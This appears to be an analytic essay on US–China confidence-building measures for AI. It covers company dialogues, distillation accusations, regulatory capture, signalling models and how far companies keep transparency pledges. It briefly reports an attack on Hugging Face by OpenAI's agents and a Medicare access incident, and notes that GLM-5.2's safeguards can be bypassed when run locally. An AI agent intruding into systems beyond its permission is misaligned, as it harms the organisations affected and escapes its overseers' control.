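Governments need companies mainly for technical detail. At the official talks in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts but the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thinks the two sides now have more to compare. The Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described its results as similar to his company's. Singer wants American officials to work closely with developers to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets or security information, and to keep the companies' own interests in mind.

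A company can also warn of a danger before anyone else has a model that poses it. According to La Nación, American officials had long put their country's lead over the best Chinese models at about six months, and some thought that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had extended it to between nine months and a year. If they were right, a prompt warning could have given Chinese banks and hospitals most of a year to prepare before a Chinese model had the same abilities. But Chinese developers would also have learned from the warning what was possible, so an American company would have to decide how much to disclose.

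Talks between companies can also help build a shared vocabulary. Kimmel points out that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting domestic technology from foreigners as well as protecting users. Glossaries help with this, but real cases might help more. For example, engineers from both countries could sort the same ten incidents into serious and minor ones to see whether they mean the same thing by "serious".

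A government can ignore whatever its companies agree in unofficial talks. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, calls this an advantage because people can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He adds that companies are generally not invited to "intergovernmental" talks, even though AI is largely a private invention. To address this, Kimmel proposes that governments ask companies and other experts for public comments before negotiating, as the US government did for its planned Board of Trade with China.

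Companies also have a stake in the trade dispute. American limits on chip exports hold back Chinese developers, so OpenAI and Anthropic gain from them while Alibaba and Moonshot lose. When an Anthropic engineer calls a Chinese model dangerous, a Chinese listener may suspect that the company wants tighter export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep those controls out of the safety dialogue. That is sensible for officials, but company employees still have a stake in the controls even when nobody mentions them.

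Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports, test methods and red-teaming results, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But she insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept a framework that the United States defined alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models and scientific exchange.

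### The dispute over copied models

Several of the companies that would have to cooperate are now making or facing accusations of theft. The accusations concern distillation, in which a developer saves money by training a model on the output of a larger, more expensive one. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a single account could easily have passed for a busy customer. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

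The White House made its own accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued their joint advisory on 8 September. CyberScoop lists the six accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). All but Moonshot and StepFun were among the 17 companies that signed the Chinese safety commitments. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also claimed that it strengthened China's military and its ability to launch cyberattacks, according to Rozen and Vicens' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026).

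Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China's advances came from scientific and technological self-reliance. In the same statement, she asked the United States to stop making false accusations and called for closer cooperation on AI.

The public evidence that the copying happened is stronger than the evidence that it matters. Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own accounts, but it competes with the companies it named, and outsiders cannot check its records. That Chinese developers depend on distillation is a much larger claim, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's wider AI sector. Mao's denial is no easier to assess, because the remarks Rozen and Vicens quote do not address the fraudulent accounts.

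The dispute also makes joint testing harder, because a Chinese laboratory that sent Claude thousands of safety questions would look much like one collecting material for distillation. Anthropic is poorly placed to reassure Beijing, which publicly criticised the company just before the official dialogue, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

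Despite the quarrel, the governments agreed on the incident channel 17 days after the agencies' advisory. Edelman argues that talks between the two countries rest on shared interests and do not require trust. Companies could probably cooperate on the same basis when the recipient can check the facts for itself. If Anthropic learned that a terrorist group was using a Moonshot model to plan an attack, it could send Moonshot the prompts, and Moonshot's engineers could try them that afternoon without taking Anthropic's word. But if DeepSeek assured American officials that the Chinese army had no special version of its model, the officials would have to trust a company they had just accused of theft.

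## Do lists shaped by companies favour measures that cost them little?

Most of what companies have done for confidence-building so far, such as testing each other's released models and attending unofficial talks, has left them free to build what they like. The measures on the 2023 list would do the same, and a sceptic could turn this into an argument:

1. AI companies helped to choose the measures.
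2. The measures were cheap for the companies, or the companies were already carrying them out.
3. The list contains no limit on what a company may train or release.
4. The companies' interests therefore shaped the list.

Companies took part in drawing up the list, and none of its measures sets limits. But it is only partly true that the measures would cost companies little. System cards do cost them little, and seven companies had already promised the White House similar reports. Incident sharing, however, could expose a company's trade secrets, and Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks could drive away customers. Hotlines would cost companies little mainly because governments would run them.

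Even if every measure had been easy for companies to accept, that would not show that their influence was the reason. Limits might be missing because states refuse them, or because lists of CBMs seldom contain them. Lists that companies influenced less can help to separate these explanations.

### Who makes the charge?

The argument has no single author. It combines points from two debates, one about CBMs for weapons and one about how companies influence AI policy. Neither debate is about the 2023 list.

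In UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, governments disagree about whether to negotiate a treaty. Several that want one worry that CBMs will become a substitute for it. According to Puscas, ten delegations, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, made this point in a 2022 proposal, as did the Non-Aligned Movement in a working paper. Pakistan added in 2023 that CBMs complement binding rules but do not replace them. Britain replied, in effect, that a treaty could not replace CBMs either and that adopting CBMs would not rule out a treaty later. Puscas observes that governments' statements about CBMs tend to match what they already want from the talks.

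These governments suspect other governments, but the worry about companies is similar, because a party that wants to avoid limits can offer openness instead.

The point about measures already under way resembles a complaint from cybersecurity. Puscas reports that many technical staff who handle cyber incidents see the UN's CBMs as a rebranding of standards that have existed for some time. She also finds broad agreement that states' joint adoption of such measures has political value. The 2023 list could be defended in the same way, but only if states adopt it. A system card that OpenAI would have published anyway becomes more useful to Beijing if Washington promises that such cards will keep coming.

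### What research on regulatory capture has found

Critics of AI policy often call this problem regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they should govern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article argues that capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, when companies know much more than their regulators, and when a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. Participants in the 2023 workshop wanted officials and technologists to talk more because of the same gap in knowledge, which is therefore a reason both to invite companies and to be wary of them.

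Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a stricter definition. They count industry influence as capture only if it helps bring about a policy outcome that goes against the public interest.

In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, most of them in the United States. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. They contacted nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table gives the channels of influence that came up most often, with a hypothetical example of how each might affect a list of CBMs.

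| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it might affect a list of CBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A company hosts the workshop that decides which measures officials hear about first |
| Advocacy | 13 | Company staff urge a government to adopt the measures they prefer |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers who need a company's money or models avoid proposals it would dislike |
| Information management | 9 | A company tells officials that a measure is harder to carry out than it is |
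| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to well-known engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Journalists repeat a company's account of what is feasible |

The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much influence it had. The interviewer also showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some of their answers.

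Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, but many were concerned about how much influence it had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, which is also the sceptic's concern. One European interviewee cited attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act through a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold for counting a model as advanced. The opposite fear, that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors, was less common in the interviews than in public debate.

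The 2023 list is a set of suggestions, and nobody has shown that it led a government to adopt a worse policy than it would have chosen otherwise, so it is not capture by Wei and colleagues' definition. It is still reasonable to worry that the list sets the agenda. Officials who start with hotlines, system cards and red teaming may argue about which to try first without asking why the list includes no limits.

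Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in a more recent paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They searched news articles about large international AI events for signs of corporate influence and found 249 instances. The most frequent kinds were efforts to shape public debate and knowledge, and violations or contentious readings of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. They used 27 established patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which likens the companies' techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

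The study also found that appeals to the national interest were among the most common justifications for these practices. This matters for CBMs because a company that dislikes a limit agreed with China can easily describe it as a gift to China. However, the study is weak evidence about the 2023 list because it draws on news articles, which would probably miss what happened in a closed workshop.

A company may not need to lobby if everyone already shares its assumptions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for such assumptions in 15 hours of recorded testimony by 21 people at six US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. The workshop left no comparable record, but its proceedings contain a likely example. Shoker and colleagues write that people in machine learning generally agree that safeguards must improve to keep up with the rapidly rising performance of language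 models. They do not discuss slowing the rise in performance, which would also narrow the gap between the two. The assumption that safeguards must keep up suits the companies, although many researchers with no stake in them would have shared it in 2023.

### How other lists compare

If companies kept limits off the 2023 list, similar lists by other people should contain some. The UN's repository of CBMs is a useful comparison because it covers armed forces and AI companies had little reason to influence it. UNODA gives more than two dozen examples of military constraints, such as reducing the number of weapons in use, taking weapons off alert, and not holding exercises during a neighbour's election. So restraint is a normal part of confidence-building. But all of these measures concern what armed forces do with existing weapons and troops, and none stops a state from developing a new weapon.

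Scholars of military AI have also proposed CBMs. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems, especially at sea and in the air. Shoker and colleagues quote them as saying that it would reduce the risk of accidental escalation and clarify how far people had intended a machine's actions. The idea resembles the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted some restrictions on military activities in international waters. Such an agreement can restrain how armed forces behave while leaving them free to develop new systems. But this is only one proposal, and it concerns weapons that governments own.

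The 2024 UNIDIR study is closer to the 2023 list in subject. Its only author, Puscas, works for UNIDIR, and the only company involvement the study acknowledges is Microsoft's support for the institute's AI programme. Puscas offers ten suggestions for states to discuss, without endorsing them. Two include restraint on use. In one, states would agree on boundaries for high-risk applications and perhaps refrain from using AI in some of them. The other is a code of conduct with red lines for autonomous weapons. None of the ten would limit the training of a model or let one state inspect another's systems.

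In May 2024, Puscas also had delegates from a diverse group of states rate each suggestion from 1 to 4 for acceptability, meaning whether it was politically feasible, and for impact, meaning how much good it would do.

| Suggestion | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Promise publicly to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold Track II exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
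| Hold regular talks between armed forces about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on boundaries for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates thought boundaries on high-risk uses would do the most good, but they found it easier to accept a promise to write a strategy document. Puscas suggests that a strategy is less politically demanding, whereas boundaries imply a commitment. So states also prefer less demanding measures, even without persuasion from companies.

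The scores are not strong evidence, because they differ little and Puscas presents them as illustrative. They also show that states dislike things other than limits. The expert group would have restricted nobody but came last, perhaps because small delegations lack the staff for another forum.

The UN's repository and the UNIDIR study also lack a limit on development, so its absence is poor evidence of company influence. The lack of any restraint on use is more suspicious, because some of the UN's constraints would be easy to adapt to AI. States that agree not to attack each other's nuclear facilities could also agree not to send AI agents into those facilities' computers. Armed forces sometimes keep exercises away from agreed air and sea routes, and developers could likewise keep agents that can attack computer networks on machines with no outside connection. The workshop had set cyber risks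 aside, which may explain why it did not propose these measures, but it also proposed no restraint for biology or military decisions.

Company interest does not explain this omission very well. In 2023 OpenAI still banned all military use of its models, so limits on how armed forces use AI would have had little effect on its business at the time. A company that hoped for defence contracts might have had more reason to object. The authors' own explanation, that states are reluctant to limit themselves, fits at least as well. However, agreed boundaries received a UNIDIR score of 3.2, between moderate and high acceptability, which suggests that the reluctance is not absolute.

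### Proposals that do set limits

Some people outside the companies have proposed limits on development, but as treaties rather than CBMs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) appeared three months after the workshop's proceedings. The draft would cap the computing power used for advanced AI, and it also provides for an international hotline, protection for whistleblowers and a review conference at least once a year. So people were already discussing a limit in 2023, and its supporters saw no conflict between a limit and a hotline.

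The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetical operations (FLOP) it takes:

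- the coalition would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ operations;
- a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring;
- a smaller run would need neither.

These limits would be severe for the companies. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed maximum, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the maximum. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could let developers improve their models without larger runs. To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000.

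Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would impose costs on industry and financial markets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. An AI company would be unlikely to write such a proposal, which gives the sceptic some support. But their beliefs explain the proposal at least as well as their independence does. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who believes this will want a ban wherever they work, while an independent scholar who doubts it may be content with a weaker measure, such as a hotline.

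The proposal also supports the view that states are the main obstacle. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist, and they repeated this when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

### Why cheap promises prove little

The sceptic's point about cost matters even if the companies had no influence on the list. A rival government wants to know whether a developer is showing restraint or racing to build the most powerful model, and a racing developer has a strong incentive to claim restraint. A costly signal is an act that shows intent because a party with the opposite intent would find it too expensive.

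Suppose that half of all developers are restrained and half are racing, and that outsiders cannot tell them apart. Being believed to be restrained is worth 5 to any developer, perhaps because foreign governments then allow it to sell more. A system card costs every developer 1, so each gains 4 by publishing one, and all of them publish. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that a developer was restrained still thinks so after reading its card.

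A training limit lowers a restrained developer's payoff by only 2, because it did not plan to go far beyond the limit. It lowers a racing developer's payoff by 8. Once the benefits of accepting the limit are included, the restrained developer gains 3 and the racing one would lose 3. If only restrained developers accept, the outsider can be certain that any developer that accepts is restrained. But if one racer in five also accepts, because it has miscalculated or hopes to cheat, then out of 100 developers split evenly between the two types, 50 restrained ones and 10 racers accept. The chance that an accepting developer is restrained is then 50 in 60, or 83%.

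| Measure | Cost to a restrained developer | Cost to a racing developer | Who accepts | Belief that an accepting developer is restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | 1 | 1 | Everyone | 50% |
| Training limit | 2 | 8 | Only restrained developers | 100% |
| Training limit, with some racers accepting anyway | 2 | 8 | All restrained developers and one racer in five | 83% |

The difference between the two costs matters more than their size. A measure that cost every developer 4 would be expensive, but each would still gain 1 by accepting it, so acceptance would not show which developers had something to hide. The sceptic's better complaint is therefore that the measures cost the same for a developer with something to hide as for one without, not simply that they cost little.

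Verification can make a system card cost more for a racing developer than for an honest one. Suppose that a racing developer has to lie in its card to look restrained, that an auditor has a 50% chance of catching the lie, and that the penalty is 10. The average penalty of 5 raises the racing developer's cost from 1 to 6, which is more than it gains from being believed. It would do better not to publish, while the card still costs an honest developer only 1. In this example, an audited card reveals as much as a training limit and costs an honest developer half as much.

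This works only if the card covers something that a developer in a race needs to hide. Readers can't learn what a developer will build next from a truthful account of a model already on sale. The company might have to disclose how much computing power it had set aside for its next model, which companies would regard as a valuable secret.

Training limits need verification too. If a racing developer could train in secret, the limit might cost it 3 instead of 8, and it would accept the limit along with everyone else. That is why Scher and colleagues spend much of their proposal on finding and monitoring chips. The lack of any verification measure may therefore be a more serious gap in the 2023 list than the lack of a training limit. Companies have reasons to dislike inspection, but the UNIDIR study has the same gap, so company influence is again not the only possible explanation.

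Even a costly measure shows only the intentions of the company that accepts it, not those of its government. If Anthropic accepted a costly limit on training, a Chinese official might believe that Anthropic was showing restraint and still worry about OpenAI or a secret government project. To reassure a rival state, a limit would have to cover every developer in the country that could build the models it restricts.

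### Why a cheap hotline is still useful

The costly-signal argument applies to measures meant to reveal intentions, whereas a hotline is meant to prevent accidental war. Suppose that such a war would cost each of two governments 1,000, and that a hotline costing each of them 1 would reduce the chance of it by two percentage points. The hotline is then worth 20 to each government. Both a peaceful government and an aggressive one would install it, because an aggressive government may want a war at a time of its choosing but gains nothing from an accidental one. Neither side therefore learns anything about the other from the decision to install the hotline, but both are safer.

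Low cost is an advantage in these measures because it makes both sides more likely to agree to them. UNODA treats low financial cost as normal for CBMs, and says states adopt them when they expect the benefits to outweigh the political drawbacks.

Several other measures on the 2023 list also work without proving anyone's intentions. A table-top exercise can show officials from both countries that they would read the same event differently. A laboratory can test its own model on dangerous requests shared by another laboratory, even one it distrusts. System cards and published military procedures are more open to the sceptic's argument, because between rivals they serve mainly as assurances. The technical details in an incident report can help anyone whose model might share the fault, but a rival has no reason to accept the reporter's word that nobody intended the result.

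A measure that is easy to adopt can also become hard to abandon. Puscas notes that governments reacted sternly when others suddenly dropped voluntary practices that had lasted for decades, such as reporting on their own nuclear activities. States had come to expect compliance even though no law required it. If American companies had described their most dangerous models to foreign governments every year for 20 years, those governments would be alarmed if the companies suddenly stopped. But AI companies have not been doing anything like this for long enough to create such expectations, and Shoker and her co-authors recommended CBMs partly because they are easy to discard.

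### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

The main defence of the 2023 list is that it was only meant as a beginning. Shoker and colleagues argue that CBMs can "start small" and build into formal rules, which is useful when states do not trust each other. UNODA says that successful CBMs can make more comprehensive agreements possible, and the UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda calls them a possible "baseline for the pursuit of legally binding measures". If this is right, leaving limits off the first list makes sense, because demanding them early might have ended discussion.

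Europe provides the best evidence. States began with voluntary notice of exercises in Helsinki in 1975 and accepted inspections in Stockholm in 1986. In the Vienna Document of 1990 they agreed to exchange military information every year. By 1999 that document also limited how many exercises of more than 40,000 troops a state could hold within three years, which Puscas gives as an example of a constraint. The measures became stricter over time, as we would expect if the defence were right, but the Cold War ended partway through. Better relations could have produced both the modest measures and the stricter ones, in which case the early steps may have contributed little to the later ones.

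Other fields are less encouraging. In 2011, members of the Biological Weapons Convention deleted a measure to promote contacts between scientists, including exchanges for joint research. Work on CBMs for outer space has stalled. In cybersecurity, European states agreed on a first set of measures in 2013 and a longer one in 2016. UN members recommended national contact points in 2021, and in 2023 they planned meetings and practice exercises for a worldwide directory of them. The early cybersecurity measures did lead to more, but the new ones were also about communication. Puscas's table of measures from several fields lists dozens of transparency and cooperation measures for biology, cyberspace and outer space, but its only constraints come from the Vienna Document, which covers armed forces in Europe. She does not claim the table is complete, but it suggests that small measures often lead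 to more of the same kind.

The case of biological weapons also shows that limits can come before CBMs. States banned the weapons and only later began to exchange forms about their laboratories, so the forms help support an existing ban. This is close to Pakistan's view that CBMs have meaning where binding rules exist.

Better evidence for the defence would show how an early measure helped to produce a later one. For example, negotiators might use several years of incident reports to decide which tests of AI agents are too dangerous to run on connected machines, and then prohibit those tests. Minutes or memoirs could show whether the reports changed anyone's position. Researchers could also compare pairs of rivals that started with similar relations, only some of which adopted CBMs, and see which pairs later accepted limits. A limit agreed while relations were still poor would be harder to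 attribute to a general improvement in relations.

Evidence could also emerge that small steps get in the way of limits. If officials began to cite a hotline or a set of system cards as a reason not to discuss limits, the governments that fear small steps will replace them would have a strong case. The public record of the channel agreed in September 2026 is too short to show either pattern.

Supporters of strict limits can also accept small steps. Scher and colleagues include a plan for building up to their agreement in stages. Unlike the workshop paper, their plan specifies where the stages should end, which makes it possible to tell whether governments are making progress or have stopped. They also worry that monitoring may become harder as chips spread and supply chains become less concentrated, so a limit that governments could check today might be impossible to check later.

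European states took eleven years to get from voluntary notice to inspections, but AI companies release new models several times a year. Governments that want to start small could avoid a similar delay by writing the next step and a deadline into the first agreement. For example, an agreement to set up an incident channel might also commit them to agree within two years on joint inspection of dangerous tests. A government that never intended to go further would find that commitment harder to make than a commitment to the channel alone.

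## Have companies kept the transparency promises they made?

Small steps build confidence only if somebody carries them out, and breaking a promise can lower confidence more than keeping it raises it. Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is restrained rather than racing. Restrained developers keep an easy promise, such as publishing a system card, 90% of the time. Racing developers keep it 60% of the time, since it demands little of them. If the developer publishes the card, the official's estimate rises only to 60%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 20%.

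The official can easily see whether a card exists. But a reassuring claim in it adds little if nobody can check it, because a developer that is racing can make the same claim.

### Three ways of scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company on each question, agreed about 76% of the time and settled disagreements with their colleagues. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

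A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they did. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, but some of them may protect their weights well without disclosing how. A high score can also mislead, because companies earned points even for things they would have done anyway. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a progress report six months after making such commitments.

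Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked companies for much more than the White House did. Their 100 questions cover how a company builds a model, what it knows about the model's risks, and who uses the model. They scored 13 companies, seven of which supplied reports. The researchers used public sources to compile reports on the other six, which included Alibaba and DeepSeek, the first two Chinese companies in the index.

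Companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two scores are hard to compare because 55 of the 100 questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several others stricter. Half as many companies supplied reports as in 2024, when companies had used them to disclose previously unpublished information. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power used for its model in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

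The most recent scores are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, three of them Chinese, on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. One of the experts was Robert Trager, who wrote the workshop's list with 22 others. The experts had 37 indicators in six areas and could weight each one as they chose. Five companies also answered a survey.

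| Company | White House commitments, % | Transparency index, out of 100 | Safety index, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80 | Middle group (average 36) | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83 | Middle group | 2.28 |
| Google | 77 | Middle group | 2.01 (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67 | Middle group | 1.32 |
| IBM | 53 | 95 | Not assessed |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Middle group | 0.87 (Alibaba Cloud) |
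| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Middle group | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Bottom group (average 15) | 0.33 |

All three studies found that no leading developer does everything outsiders ask, but they rank companies differently because they measure different things. IBM was average on the White House commitments but has the highest transparency score on record, partly because it describes its training data and energy use, which the White House had not asked about. DeepSeek did better than xAI on transparency and slightly worse on safety. DeepSeek publishes a good deal about how it builds its models but little about their dangers.

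The scorers' views also affect the results. The safety index scores companies partly on whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company could reject that call and still be candid with foreign governments. The other two studies involve fewer judgement calls, but they are not fully independent of each other because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

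A more serious limit is that all three depend on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, an assumption a rival government is unlikely to make.

### Results for each kind of measure

Companies have done best at publishing system cards and similar reports, at least on subjects that help them sell their products. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, and all but Apple described inappropriate uses. Companies disclosed less about risks, meeting an average of 32% of the transparency index's criteria in that area. Anthropic and OpenAI met 60%, Google and Meta 20%, and xAI none.

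The gap is wider for the information that would reveal the most to a rival about a race. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the nine criteria on computing power, and DeepSeek met four. The criteria include how much computing power a company used for its final training run and how it divides its computers between teams.

Incident sharing is harder to score because outsiders cannot count incidents that nobody reported. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether companies had somewhere to share information. All 16 did, since they had joined a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute, but only seven belonged to a forum whose members clearly exchanged information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the government non-public information, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

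Such an arrangement shows that a company can report an incident, but gives little evidence of whether it will do so in time. OpenAI had one with its own government, yet Australia learned of the Medicare access 84 days after it began. The public record also depends on whether victims disclose attacks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has wondered what would have happened if his company had not disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents.

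The companies' best result in the White House study was on watermarks and other provenance methods, where they averaged 92%. But half of them passed automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, though Apple scored zero. The commitment left out text, so the scores don't cover written statements.

Many companies red-team their models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence of testing all the risks named in the commitments. By 2026 the safety index had found that no company had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model made people better at causing serious harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

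The timing of outside tests was also a problem. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after many of its staff had been using it for some time. No other company disclosed when its outside tests took place relative to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse. The Medicare case showed why the period of internal use before outside testing is finished matters to a foreign government.

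### What Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the 17 companies that signed the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024. The transparency index gives an early indication of how well they have kept them. In 2025, DeepSeek met one of the index's five criteria on risks and Alibaba met none. Neither met any of the seven criteria on monitoring a model after release, which include disclosing security incidents and misuse.

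Concordia AI, a Beijing research group, provides more recent evidence. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the group's annual report on the country in July 2026. Thorbecke cites the group's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. This is a low standard, since a company could meet it by reporting on one model and not on several others.

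Chinese companies may tell their own government more than these figures show. Chinese regulators can require developers to register their algorithms, assess the security of a service before launch and label AI-generated content. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this is partly why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises. Chinese law, for example, requires developers to do the labelling that American companies pledged to the White House. But what companies tell Chinese regulators does not reassure the US government unless the Chinese government passes it on.

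Chinese testing bodies have a similar problem. CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese government, tests companies' models with the alliance that organised the 2024 commitments. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, these tests have found high risks, but most of the reported results do not identify the model, so foreign readers cannot tell whether its developer fixed it. CAICT did publish full security results for 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT also acknowledges that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on extreme risks and malicious intent. A good score on a Chinese test may therefore provide little information about biological weapons risks.

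Published weights partly make up for thin reports. Because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, was able to examine the model. It found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than those of the American models it was compared with, though the model seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI also warned that anyone running the model on their own machines could get round the safeguards. An American official can check a claim about GLM-5.2 more easily than a Chinese official can check one about Claude, even though Chinese developers score poorly on disclosure in the indices.

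### Promises that companies missed or rewrote

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework describes which dangerous abilities a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 companies with a published policy around the time of the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), which tracks companies' promises, was stricter and judged that most of the original 16 signatories had not met every part of the commitment. It included Meta and xAI among them even though both had published something.

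Meta and xAI later caught up, publishing fuller frameworks by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral and Z.ai still had none, more than a year after the deadline they had agreed to in Seoul. The institute nevertheless gave some credit to companies that had only signed such commitments, which one of its reviewers dismissed as "generic".

Other companies published their frameworks and then weakened them. The best-known case is Anthropic, which had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

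Anthropic's original pledge was valuable partly because it did not depend on anyone else. The new condition implies a familiar and reasonable objection to stopping alone. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. A company that has fallen behind also has less influence over the rest of the industry. This objection was just as true when Anthropic made the original pledge.

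The safety index's reviewers replied that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. If every company will pause only when its competitors cannot catch up, each has an excuse to continue. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

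Under this condition, a Chinese developer coming close to Anthropic's abilities could by itself release Anthropic from any expectation of a pause, so Beijing would be relying on a promise that its own companies' success could cancel. But officials who never believed the unconditional pledge may find the new one more honest. Anthropic also announced the change publicly, so foreign governments did not have to discover it during a crisis.

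Anthropic's conduct has not simply followed its promises. Later in 2026, with the new policy already in force, it paused some of its training for several weeks after two incidents. The safety index does not cover the pause because its evidence ends in June. Such a pause is more persuasive than a pledge, but it gives a rival little basis for predicting what Anthropic will do next time.

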